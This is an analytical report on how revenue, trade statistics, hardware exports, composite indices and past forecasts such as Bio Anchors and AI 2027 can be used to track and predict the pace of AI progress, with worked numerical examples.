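Revenue growth appears to depend on more than model capability. Anthropic grew more than four times as much as OpenAI, although Woolf considers GPT-6 Astra's performance comparable to that of Anthropic's Fable. New models can still affect when revenue grows. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's recovery to demand for its newer models and business products. The Straits Times also credits aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, so the jump doesn't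 measure the value of better models alone.

Business adoption explains more of OpenAI's recent growth than consumer sales do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and that its business sales doubled in the third quarter to about half of revenue. On those figures, business sales rose from $2.5 billion to $5 billion while consumer sales rose from $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so businesses accounted for about three-quarters of the growth. Some of them may have bought AI because it had improved, but others may have taken a year to approve tools that already worked.

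The supply of computing power matters too, because developers need chips to produce the answers they sell. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing power has grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue has grown at about the same rate as its spending, but Anthropic's has grown about three times as much. Anthropic must therefore have earned much more from each dollar of computing power, perhaps by running its models more efficiently or using a larger share of its chips for customers.

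Chips can also support more work than you would expect from their raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Computing power was still scarce enough to be expensive. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because of costly short-term computing contracts.

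Revenue is therefore a better measure of how widely customers use AI than of the pace of progress, but even its measure of use is imprecise because prices have changed so much. Adjusted for falling prices, Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth becomes about 20-fold at Zhu's rate and 64-fold at the rate for science questions.

### What the figures leave out

A developer that gives a model away records no sale, however good the model is. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A Simple Model, citing The Information, reports that open models' share of tokens on one service for software developers rose from 34% in January to about 65% in June.

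Companies earn money by hosting open models, but much less than by selling access to closed ones. DeepSeek launched V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a customer switches to the cheaper model for the same work, they pay 97% less for input, and AI revenue falls even though AI does as much work as before.

Revenue also excludes internal use. When Sol improved the software that runs it, nobody paid OpenAI for the work, so the result appeared only as lower costs. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research would report no revenue from it, although that model might speed up development of the next model more than any product would.

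Revenue also excludes the value that customers gain from lower prices. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% for $33.27. Three months later Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33, OpenAI reports, and the July price cut would have lowered that cost to about 27 cents. OpenAI would need to sell about 125 times as many of these searches to earn the same revenue. But customers buy more as prices fall. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that gives programmers access to many models, showing that the average price of a token fell by 57% between April and October 2026 while total spending rose.

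## What do trade statistics record when AI crosses borders?

Trade statistics record payments and shipments. They show the trade in AI chips and servers fairly well, but they include sales of AI models only within much larger totals and omit models that people download for free. Some hardware figures are published within days, while royalty figures come out late and depend heavily on tax planning, so royalties are of little use for tracking the pace of AI progress.

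### What the WTO simulated in 2024

The main numbers in the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence*, first published in November 2024, come from a simulation of how AI might change all kinds of trade by 2040. The report doesn't measure trade in AI models or licences.

The simulation divides the world economy into regions and industries and calculates the prices at which supply meets demand each year. WTO economists ran it without AI, then again with more productive workers and with trade made cheaper by better logistics, easier compliance with regulations and machine translation.

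The scenarios combine two productivity estimates with two assumptions about who benefits. The optimistic estimate, from Goldman Sachs, is that generative AI will raise workers' productivity by about 1.5% a year for a decade. The cautious one, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is a gain of 0.55% to 0.71% over the whole decade, on a somewhat different measure of productivity. In the "global synergy" scenarios, all economies gain equally, and middle-skilled workers gain more than highly skilled ones. In the "tech divergence" scenarios, highly skilled workers and the economies best prepared for AI gain most.

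AI adds almost 14 percentage points to the growth of world trade by 2040 in the scenario with high productivity and even adoption, and just under 7 in the one with low productivity and uneven adoption. The productivity estimates are much further apart than that, but cheaper trade provides much of the gain in every scenario, which narrows the gap between the results.

The pace of AI progress is an assumption in this simulation, so the results are not evidence about it. The simulation also leaves out the chips and telecoms equipment that countries must buy before they can use AI, which is partly why computers and electronics are among the industries where it predicts little extra trade. In the first half of 2026, AI-related goods such as chips and servers accounted for 47% of the growth in world goods trade, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle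 East disruption* (2026).

A year after the first simulation, the WTO published another in its World Trade Report 2025, which projected that trade in 2040 would be 34% to 37% higher than it would be without AI. The earlier result is a share of trade in 2023, which was smaller than the trade projected for 2040, so converting the two to the same units would widen the gap between them. New assumptions can evidently change such estimates much more than a year of actual trade could.

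*Trading with Intelligence* also warns that past trends in AI are "often insufficient to predict the duration or trajectory of future advancements". An example is the estimate it repeats that the computing power used to train AI has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown nearly 12-fold a year. Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year.

### Where an AI sale is recorded

A country's balance of payments records its transactions with the rest of the world. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) writes the manual that most countries follow, and its new edition covers AI by name. The table applies the rules in the IMF's draft chapter, *Chapter 11 Services Account*.

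| What a foreign customer does | Where the payment is recorded |
|---|---|
| Subscribes to a model or pays by the token | Computer services |
| Pays for the right to distribute a model to others | Charges for the use of intellectual property |
| Licenses an AI patent | Charges for the use of intellectual property |
| Buys an AI patent outright | Research and development services |
| Buys all the rights to a model | Computer services |
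| Buys chips, servers or a robot with built-in AI | Goods |
| Downloads a model for free | Nowhere |

AI developers mostly export access to their models, which trade statistics don't count under intellectual property. The computer services category isn't a good substitute, because it also includes computer repairs, web hosting and the validation of cryptocurrency transactions.

The draft lists chatbots under computer services, but puts those that summarise information or translate under information services. Many people use the same chatbot for both kinds of service, and the IMF accepts that some of its categories may overlap in practice.

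Trade statistics can count some products partly as goods and partly as services. If a buyer in Germany imports an electric car with basic self-driving software, the whole price counts as goods. If the buyer later pays the foreign manufacturer to unlock better software, that payment should count as a service. The upgrade may greatly improve the car's AI without changing the goods figures.

### One subscription, three sets of books

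Suppose a German company pays €100 for a subscription to an American AI model. The developer can sell the subscription directly from the United States or through a subsidiary in Ireland, where taxes on profits are low. If it uses the subsidiary, the developer can license the model to the subsidiary or transfer the rights. In this simplified example, the subsidiary spends €10 on staff and offices, and there are no taxes or other costs.

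| € | Direct sale | Irish subsidiary pays for a licence | Irish subsidiary owns the rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exports of computer services | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| US receipts for the use of intellectual property | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| US income from the subsidiary's profit | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Irish exports of computer services | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| World services exports | 100 | 170 | 100 |

The customer gets the same model for the same price in all three cases. But US royalty receipts are €70 in one case and zero in the others, and the licence makes world services exports 70% larger. A developer that moved its rights to Ireland could eliminate its US royalty receipts in a year when its models improved faster than ever. If it sold the rights to the subsidiary, the sale could appear as a large, one-off US export.

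The developer could also sell through a German subsidiary that serves customers from its own data centre. The subscription would then be a domestic sale, and only the profit sent home would cross a border.

It is also hard to say which country supplied the service. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a draft by staff of the IMF and other statistical agencies, gives an example. A customer in country A pays 100 to a headquarters in country C, which passes 60 to a subsidiary in country B, where the data centre is. Ideally, statisticians would record that B sold 100 of services to A and sent 40 of profit to C.

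In practice, the guidance recommends following the payments, so C exports 100 to A and B exports 60 to C. Services trade then totals 160 instead of 100. The guidance recommends this anyway because processing often moves between sites, and even the provider may not know where a particular job ran. It also notes that several billing centres in Luxembourg invoice for cloud services although their companies have neither their headquarters nor their cloud-related intellectual property there.

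### A free Chinese model

Suppose a start-up in San Francisco downloads an open-weight model that a Chinese company trained. The start-up adapts the model into a coding assistant, runs it on chips rented from an American cloud company and sells a subscription to a German customer for $100.

Suppose an American start-up downloads a free Chinese AI model, runs it on chips rented from an American cloud company, and sells $100 of computer services to a customer abroad. The United States records a $100 export of computer services. It doesn't record the download as an import from China because nobody paid for it, and the chip rental is a domestic transaction. The only related import is the hardware, which the cloud company may have bought from Taiwan a year earlier. The accounts therefore show an American AI export with no Chinese contribution. If the start-up had paid the Chinese developer for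 access, the United States would have recorded an import of computer services.

The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Guidance Note on Treatment of “free” Digital Products* (2021) traces statisticians' debate about free products back to television in the 1950s. Some people think GDP omits free online services, while others reply that it already captures them indirectly. That reply works best for services funded by advertising. An open-weight model carries no advertisements, so there may be no related payment to count.

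The new international standards include an optional account that values some free online content at what it cost to produce. This method would give misleading results for open-weight models. If two models had the same abilities but one had cost a tenth as much to train, the cheaper one would be valued at a tenth as much as the other.

The gap in the data is probably growing. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report which found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models. Such widespread use is good evidence that Chinese models have become useful, but it could leave recorded imports from China unchanged.

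### Royalties and services exports

World receipts for the use of intellectual property come to roughly half a trillion dollars a year. They cover drug patents, films, franchises and brand names as well as software, so a successful new medicine could change the total more than a new AI model could. The figures don't show AI separately.

US services exports exceeded $1.1 trillion in 2024, an average of at least $275 billion a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue grew from about $5 billion to $27 billion in the year to September 2026. If half of that revenue had come from direct exports throughout, the growth would have raised US services exports by only about 4%, a change that a good or bad year for tourism could hide.

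Reuters reported in October 2026 that the WTO had cut its forecast for that year's growth in services trade from 4.8% to 3.3% because the war in the Middle East had raised the cost of aviation fuel. Anyone using total services trade to track AI would have seen a slowdown, even though AI developers' sales grew several-fold that year.

### The boom in AI-related goods

Trade in what the WTO calls AI-enabling goods, such as semiconductors and servers, has accelerated sharply. The growth rates in the first row of the table come from the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, as reported in *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (Keaten, 2026). The second row uses Epoch AI's estimates of spending on AI chips.

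| Growth on a year earlier | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World trade in AI-enabling goods | 16% | 31% | 67% |
| Spending on AI chips | 209% | 63% | – |

Trade in AI-enabling goods grew slowest in 2024, when spending on AI chips tripled. The WTO's category also includes a lot of ordinary electronics, which probably diluted the effect of the AI boom on the total at first. The invented figures below show how a total's growth rate can rise even if the growth rates of its two parts don't.

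| Year | AI hardware | Other electronics | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 90 | 130 | 18% |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 31% |

If trade in AI hardware doubles every year and trade in other electronics stays flat, the growth rate of the total can still triple over time, because AI hardware makes up a rising share of it. Some of the acceleration in the WTO's figures probably comes from this effect. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence that investment in AI sped up, and even weaker evidence that AI progress did.

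The WTO also seems to have changed what it counts. In *AI investment and Middle East conflict shape outlook for global trade*, an article on the WTO's March forecast, Staiger (2026) gives growth for 2025 as 21.9%, not the 31% he gave in October. The October figures suggest a narrower list of products. World goods trade grew by 15% in value in the first half of 2026, and the listed products accounted for 47% of that growth, or about 7 percentage points. To contribute that much while growing by 67%, they must have made up about 10.5% of trade a year earlier, but the WTO had put their share at 15% in 2025. A shorter list of faster-growing products would explain both the higher growth and the smaller share, although revised data may account for some of the change.

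Trade values also reflect changes in prices. In the first half of 2026, world goods trade rose 15% by value but only 3.5% by volume. Reuters attributes the gap to higher energy prices and strong demand for AI-enabling goods. If buyers pay twice as much for the same chips, the recorded value of that trade doubles, but they can't train larger models with them.

Supply chains that cross several borders also inflate the level of recorded trade. Suppose South Korea sells memory worth $10,000 to Taiwan, where a manufacturer builds it into a processor worth $40,000. A factory in Mexico puts the processor into a server and sells it to the United States for $50,000. The three shipments add up to $100,000 of trade for one $50,000 server. If the factory moved to Texas, recorded trade would fall to $50,000 with no change in computing power.

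### Which figures arrive in time?

The fastest useful trade data on AI components come from South Korea, a leading producer of memory chips, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors and many of its AI servers.

| Series | Usual delay |
|---|---|
| South Korean chip exports | One day after the month ends, with partial figures sooner |
| Taiwanese exports | About a week after the month ends |
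| US services exports | About five weeks after the month ends |
| WTO figures on AI-enabling goods | 100 days after the half-year ended, in 2026 |
| World charges for the use of intellectual property | The following year |

US services trade data come out sooner than many people assume, but the monthly figures are partly estimates because the underlying surveys are quarterly. The figures also combine AI with all other computer services.

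Hardware exports also come earlier in a model's development than royalties do, which makes them a more useful indicator. A server that leaves Taiwan in March might be running by June, and a developer could release a model trained on it before the end of the year. Royalties on that model would come only after customers had started using it, and the world total for royalties would come later still.

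Taiwanese and South Korean export figures are most useful as an early estimate of chip sales, which Nvidia and other companies report each quarter. The export figures may reveal a sudden change a month or two before those reports. But South Korea's memory chips also go into phones and laptops, and their prices can swing widely. A forecaster who already has good data on chip sales would learn little more from the export figures.

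Even the trade figures are hard to predict, as the WTO's forecasts show. In October 2025 its economists expected goods trade to grow by 0.5% in 2026, according to a WTO monitoring report. They raised this to 1.9% in March 2026 and to 3.9% in October. Staiger explained that they had expected growth in AI-enabling goods to moderate as the market became saturated, and were surprised by its strength. In March he had estimated that continued strong demand for AI goods could add 0.5 percentage points to the forecast. The October revision added 2 percentage points, though part of that came from energy and fertiliser supplies adapting to the war.

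### Tariffs and export controls

Importers often stock up before a tariff takes effect. If a company normally imports 100 servers a quarter, it might import 150 in the quarter before the tariff and 50 in the quarter after. Its imports would fall by two-thirds, but it could still install 100 servers in each quarter.

Stockpiling affected total trade in early 2025. Keaten (2025), in *WTO says AI related buying binge and a spike in US imports*, reported record US inventories and a surge in North American imports. That surge was mainly in medicines and precious metals, mostly gold. AI-related goods accounted for 42% of the growth in world trade. Stockpiling might explain part of that growth, but trade in these goods sped up in 2026, when it should have fallen back if stockpiling had been the main cause.

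Tariffs also change the routes goods take. US imports from China fell by 29% in 2025, while China sent more of its exports to Asia, Africa and Latin America. Some Chinese components probably still reached the United States inside products assembled elsewhere. Trade between two countries is therefore a poor guide to how much each depends on the other's technology.

Governments also restrict AI hardware directly. Quantitative restrictions on AI-related goods, such as bans, quotas and licensing requirements, rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024, according to TheCable's *WTO AI could lift global trade by 40 by 2040*. The United States, for example, limits exports of advanced AI chips to China. A fall in recorded chip sales to China might mean that Chinese developers have less computing power, but they might also have bought Chinese chips, which involve no international trade, or smuggled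 foreign ones, which customs data miss or assign to the wrong country.

Developers can also rent chips abroad. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, the hardware counts as Malaysia's import, and the rent counts as China's import of computer services. However, under the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' guidance, a customer with a long-term contract for a dedicated server counts as its owner if the customer bears the operating risk. The accounts then treat the deal like a purchase on credit, although the server never leaves Malaysia.

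A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Malaysia's chip imports might fall as suppliers send the chips to American data centres instead. That would hurt Chinese developers, but the world's total computing power would be unchanged, and the best models might improve just as fast. Forecasters tracking the frontier therefore need total hardware exports to all destinations. Figures for individual countries are useful only for studying who has access to the chips.

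## How can these indicators be combined into a forecast, and how well has that worked?

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts what research would most improve forecasts of AI progress. The experts wanted to know which indicators, such as computing power, talent or investment, are most useful, and how to tell whether an indicator is informative. They rated how best to check forecasts against data as the most important question, at 4.6 out of 5.

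Several forecasts are now old enough to check. Forecasters have predicted spending and computing power fairly well, but have done much worse at predicting how much progress the spending would produce. None of these forecasts shows that economic data improve on the capability trend as a predictor of progress.

### Four ways to use an indicator

The simplest method is to extend a trend. In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Sarma and colleagues explain that at that pace, AI agents would complete week-long projects by the late 2020s, while at the faster pace of recent models, they would do so in late 2026 or early 2027. The best models reached about a working week in November 2026, so the faster trend was right, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. This forecast needed no economic data, but the forecaster had to choose which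 period's trend to extend.

Forecasters can also project inputs such as spending and use a model of AI development to estimate when they will be enough to produce a given level of AI. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, based partly on the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected spending, the price of computing and algorithmic efficiency to find when a developer could afford that much. A collapse in investment would change this forecast immediately, whereas a forecast extrapolated from capability trends would change only after capability had slowed.

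A composite index averages many series into a single score, usually to rank countries.

Nowcasting uses data that are published quickly to estimate data that are published later. Suppose that chip sales have typically risen 0.8% for every 1% rise in Taiwanese server exports (an invented figure). If exports rose 20% this quarter, a forecaster could estimate that chip sales rose about 16%, weeks before the chip companies report. Nowcasting is less useful for estimating the capability of public models, because testers often publish scores soon after a release. It would be more valuable for the unreleased models that developers use in their own research, but outsiders have little data on them.

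### What goes into Stanford's index

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe one of the most detailed composite indices. It compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars" such as research, the economy and infrastructure. Each indicator becomes a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

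The tool takes a weighted average of the scores within each pillar, then a weighted average of the pillar scores. An indicator's weight in the final score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. The table shows a few of these final weights.

| Indicator | Share of the final score |
|---|---|
| Exports of semiconductor parts | 4.6% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
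| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable machine-learning models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |
| AI patents granted | 3.3% |
| Gender balance among AI workers | 2.9% |

Four senior members of the Stanford team separately chose weights for the tool's indicators, and the tool uses the median of their choices. They also lowered the weights of indicators with poor data, so a low weight doesn't always mean the team thought the indicator unimportant. Under the default weights, a country's score gains more from publishing an AI strategy than it could from leading the world in notable models. Users can set their own weights with sliders.

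The index scores countries relative to one another. This suits a tool for comparing countries, but it means no choice of weights would make the index measure the pace of AI progress worldwide. In 2023 the United States had the most private AI investment, $67.2 billion, so it scored 100 points on that indicator. China had $7.8 billion, so it scored about 12 points if the lowest country had almost none. If investment doubled in every country, all of these scores would stay the same.

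The index is also published with a delay. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) came out in November 2025 with data only through 2024. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the new edition scores 23 indicators instead of 42. India rose from fourth to third, but the change of method makes it hard to tell how much of that rise is real.

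Governments often choose indicators because other governments use them. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) started with 56 candidate indicators for Brazil and favoured those that appear often in other countries' strategies. This is a reasonable way to choose indicators for monitoring a policy, but it doesn't test whether they predict anything.

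### How to test an indicator

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a small experiment in forecasting the best score on a language benchmark at a fixed date from the size of the largest model and the largest cleaned dataset. Forecasters could test funding, patents or exports in the same way, by checking against later data whether the indicator improves on a forecast from the capability trend.

The invented figures below cover the five years used for fitting.

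| Year | Growth in spending the year before | Gain in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10 |
| 2 | 60% | 12 |
| 3 | 30% | 9 |
| 4 | 70% | 13 |
| 5 | 50% | 11 |

The baseline forecast is the average past gain, 11 points a year. The rival forecast uses spending:

gain = 6 + 0.1 × percentage growth in spending

This formula fits all five years perfectly. The next table applies both forecasts to three new years, with two possible sets of results.

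| Year | Growth in spending the year before | Forecast without spending | Forecast with spending | Actual gain, case A | Actual gain, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 11 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 7 | 20% | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 8 | 60% | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Average error without spending | | | | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Average error with spending | | | | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Spending greatly improves the forecast in case A but makes it more than three times worse in case B, even though spending explained the past perfectly there.

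Even case A is weak evidence, because a useless indicator with an even chance of beating the baseline each year would win three years in a row one time in eight. A researcher who tried 20 such indicators, each with four possible lead times, could expect about ten of the 80 combinations to pass by luck. The researcher should therefore choose the indicator and its lead time before looking at the results. The test should also use spending figures as first published.

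The usual evidence for an indicator is a chart of about a dozen yearly points in which the indicator and AI capability both rise. This proves little, because two rising series can correlate strongly even when they grow in different ways. For example, the numbers from 1 to 12 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, although the numbers rise steadily and the squares accelerate.

Comparing yearly changes removes the shared trend but leaves little evidence. The best-documented change in the pace of AI progress came in 2024, so a dozen yearly points contain roughly one useful event, and any series that happened to jump a year earlier would seem to have predicted it. Comparing developers would provide more evidence. If the developers whose computing power grew fastest in one year usually improved their models fastest in the next, that would be a better reason to trust growth in computing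 power as an indicator than another series that rises alongside AI progress.

### Cotra's 2020 report

According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in computing power by 2025. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of frontier training runs in early 2026 at $100 million to $1 billion, so Cotra's assumption was at the top of that range. Cotra had already lowered the odds of a $1 billion run by 2025 in a 2022 update.

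A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, did worse than Cotra despite having two more years of information. In 2022 their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and developers had passed that figure by 2023. Their forecast may have been too low because, by Hadshar's account, many of them added a modest increase to current costs, while Cotra asked how much companies would be willing to pay for a very valuable system.

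Cotra assumes that spending will double every two years from 2025 to 2040, or grow about 1.4-fold a year. This looks too low, since Epoch AI's latest estimate is that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* uses an even longer doubling time of three years. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the growth of spending was the largest cause of the change.

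The biggest error in Cotra's report so far was in algorithmic efficiency. The blogger Scott Alexander scored the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold that Cotra assumed, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's newer best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make the error larger.

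Cotra based this assumption mainly on a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computing power needed to match the oldest model had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability. Later research found instead that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had warned that this assumption was the least-researched part of the forecast.

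A simplified version of the model shows what the error does to a date. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, closing the gap takes

12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years

That is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own dates were later, partly because she expected growth to slow.

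*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle that until such a system exists. For the pace of progress, growth rates matter more than the total computing power needed. Cotra was roughly right about spending but still underestimated yearly growth in effective compute by a factor of three, which is a problem for anyone who relies on investment data.

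### Goldman Sachs and *AI 2027*

In August 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs projected that AI investment could approach $200 billion worldwide by 2025. Whether they were right depends on what counts as investment:

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI chip purchases | $196 billion |
| Private funding of AI companies | $211 billion to $259 billion |
| Capital expenditure of four big cloud companies | $376 billion |

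The projection was very close for chips and slightly low for private funding. It was probably far too low for the whole build-out, even allowing for the cloud companies' spending that had nothing to do with AI. The most likely reason is that these companies built data centres much faster than almost anyone expected in 2023. Even a perfect spending forecast would not have been enough to predict how capable the models of 2025 would be.

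*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, forecast inputs in more detail. It projected that the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Epoch AI's latest single-year estimate is 2.6-fold, so the projection was close but slightly low. One likely reason is that chip performance per dollar jumped in 2025.

The scenario's more famous claim, that AI could automate AI research and far surpass human abilities by about 2027, is harder to score because the date has not passed. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo's own estimate for artificial general intelligence had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by early 2026. Kokotajlo's team attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the work itself. A shortage of computing power was not a cause. As with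 Cotra's forecast, the uncertain part was how much progress the inputs would produce.

People who forecast AI capability directly have also tended to guess too low. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that compared forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023 with the actual scores. On a mathematics test, the actual score was far into the upper tail of the predicted range. A group of superforecasters underestimated progress most, and continued to do so in the second year, after machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Knowledge of the field seems to have mattered more here than general forecasting skill.

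### What can break the link

An indicator can pass every test on past data and then fail because the connection between money and progress has changed.

When power or chips are scarce, spending can rise faster than computing power. If a new data centre waits a year for a grid connection, its cost appears in capital expenditure long before it provides any computing power. Shortages also raise prices. If a developer spends 50% more on renting chips while rents rise by 30%, it gets only about 15% more computing power (1.5 ÷ 1.3). A forecaster who tracked spending alone would therefore expect too much progress. A lending freeze would be less misleading because it would show up as a fall in spending.

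A forecast based on spending would be too low if AI began to do AI research. In Douglas and Verstyuk's production function, doubling computing power raises research output by only 15%, because the number of researchers stays the same. If AI running on those chips could do all the researchers' work, doubling the chips would also double the research workforce, and output would double. With partial automation, the increase would fall in between, because the number of people would still limit the work that AI could not do.

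Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most important leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that developers track how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last and what share of code AI writes. Most of these data are private, and the researchers who report on automation often work for companies that benefit from impressive figures. More automation also doesn't guarantee faster progress, because developers may need it just to maintain the current pace as improvements get harder to find.

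By making patents cheaper to draft, AI could increase filings without any increase in invention. Suppose a company has 100 patentable ideas a year and pays $10,000 to draft each application. If 20 of the ideas are worth more than that, it files 20 applications. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000 and 60 ideas are now worth the expense, filings triple although the company is no more inventive. Counts of international patent families should be less affected, because companies would still have to pay foreign filing fees.

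According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. China's subsidised patents are an example. Capability measures have the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different one.

Forecasts can also influence the outcome. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry used it as a shared plan, which helped make it come true. A widely believed forecast of fast AI progress could likewise attract the investment that makes fast progress possible. Investment would then partly reflect the forecast, so it could not independently confirm it.

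### Which indicators to watch

Sarma and colleagues give trends in computing power and capital investment a high rating for robustness as signals, the continuation of scaling laws a medium rating, and specific dates for artificial general intelligence a low one. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, and explicitly do not cover how accurately it predicts a date.

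The high rating for investment also seems to overstate how independent it is as evidence. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that the biggest investors are often the companies making the boldest predictions, and that a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind. Heavy investment is therefore good evidence that developers will have more computing power, but weaker evidence that they know how fast AI will improve.

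Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend checking several imperfect indicators frequently, forecasting milestones six to 24 months ahead and recording whose forecasts are right. They also suggest events that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those of the best models will reach two working weeks in about March 2027.

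The ranking below weighs how soon each series appears against how closely it follows the development of the best models. It is a judgement, because no series has a long enough record for a convincing test. The table leaves out capability measures because they are the baseline that every indicator has to improve on.

| Rank | Indicator | When it appears | Relevance to pace | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
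| 1 | Frontier developers' computing power and spending on it | Quarterly for some developers, irregularly for others | High | Adjusting forecasts for the next generation of models |
| 2 | AI chip sales | Weeks after the quarter | Medium to high | Estimating total computing power |
| 3 | Cloud companies' capital expenditure | Weeks after the quarter | Medium | Spotting a change in data-centre building |
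| 4 | Taiwanese and South Korean hardware exports | Days after the month | Medium to low | Nowcasting chip sales |
| 5 | Frontier developers' funding, added up over a year | Weeks, with some revisions | Medium to low | Judging whether they can keep spending |
| 6 | Price of a fixed level of ability | Days to weeks | Medium to low | Tracking how quickly cheaper models catch up |
| 7 | AI developers' revenue | Weeks after the quarter | Low | Tracking adoption |
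| 8 | Share prices of AI companies | Immediately | Low | Warning of trouble with finance |
| 9 | Total AI venture funding | Weeks, with large revisions | Low | Following start-ups |
| 10 | Generative AI patent families | About 18 months after filing, or more | Very low | Finding new methods that are spreading |
| 11 | World royalties for intellectual property | The following year | Almost none | Studying trade and tax |

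Forecasters should start with the capability trend and adjust it only when one of the top three indicators moves well away from its own trend. The adjustment should usually be small, since even halving the growth in training costs would reduce the ECI's yearly gain by only a few points. A credible report that AI had taken over much of a frontier developer's research would justify a larger change, because the past relationship between spending and progress might no longer hold.
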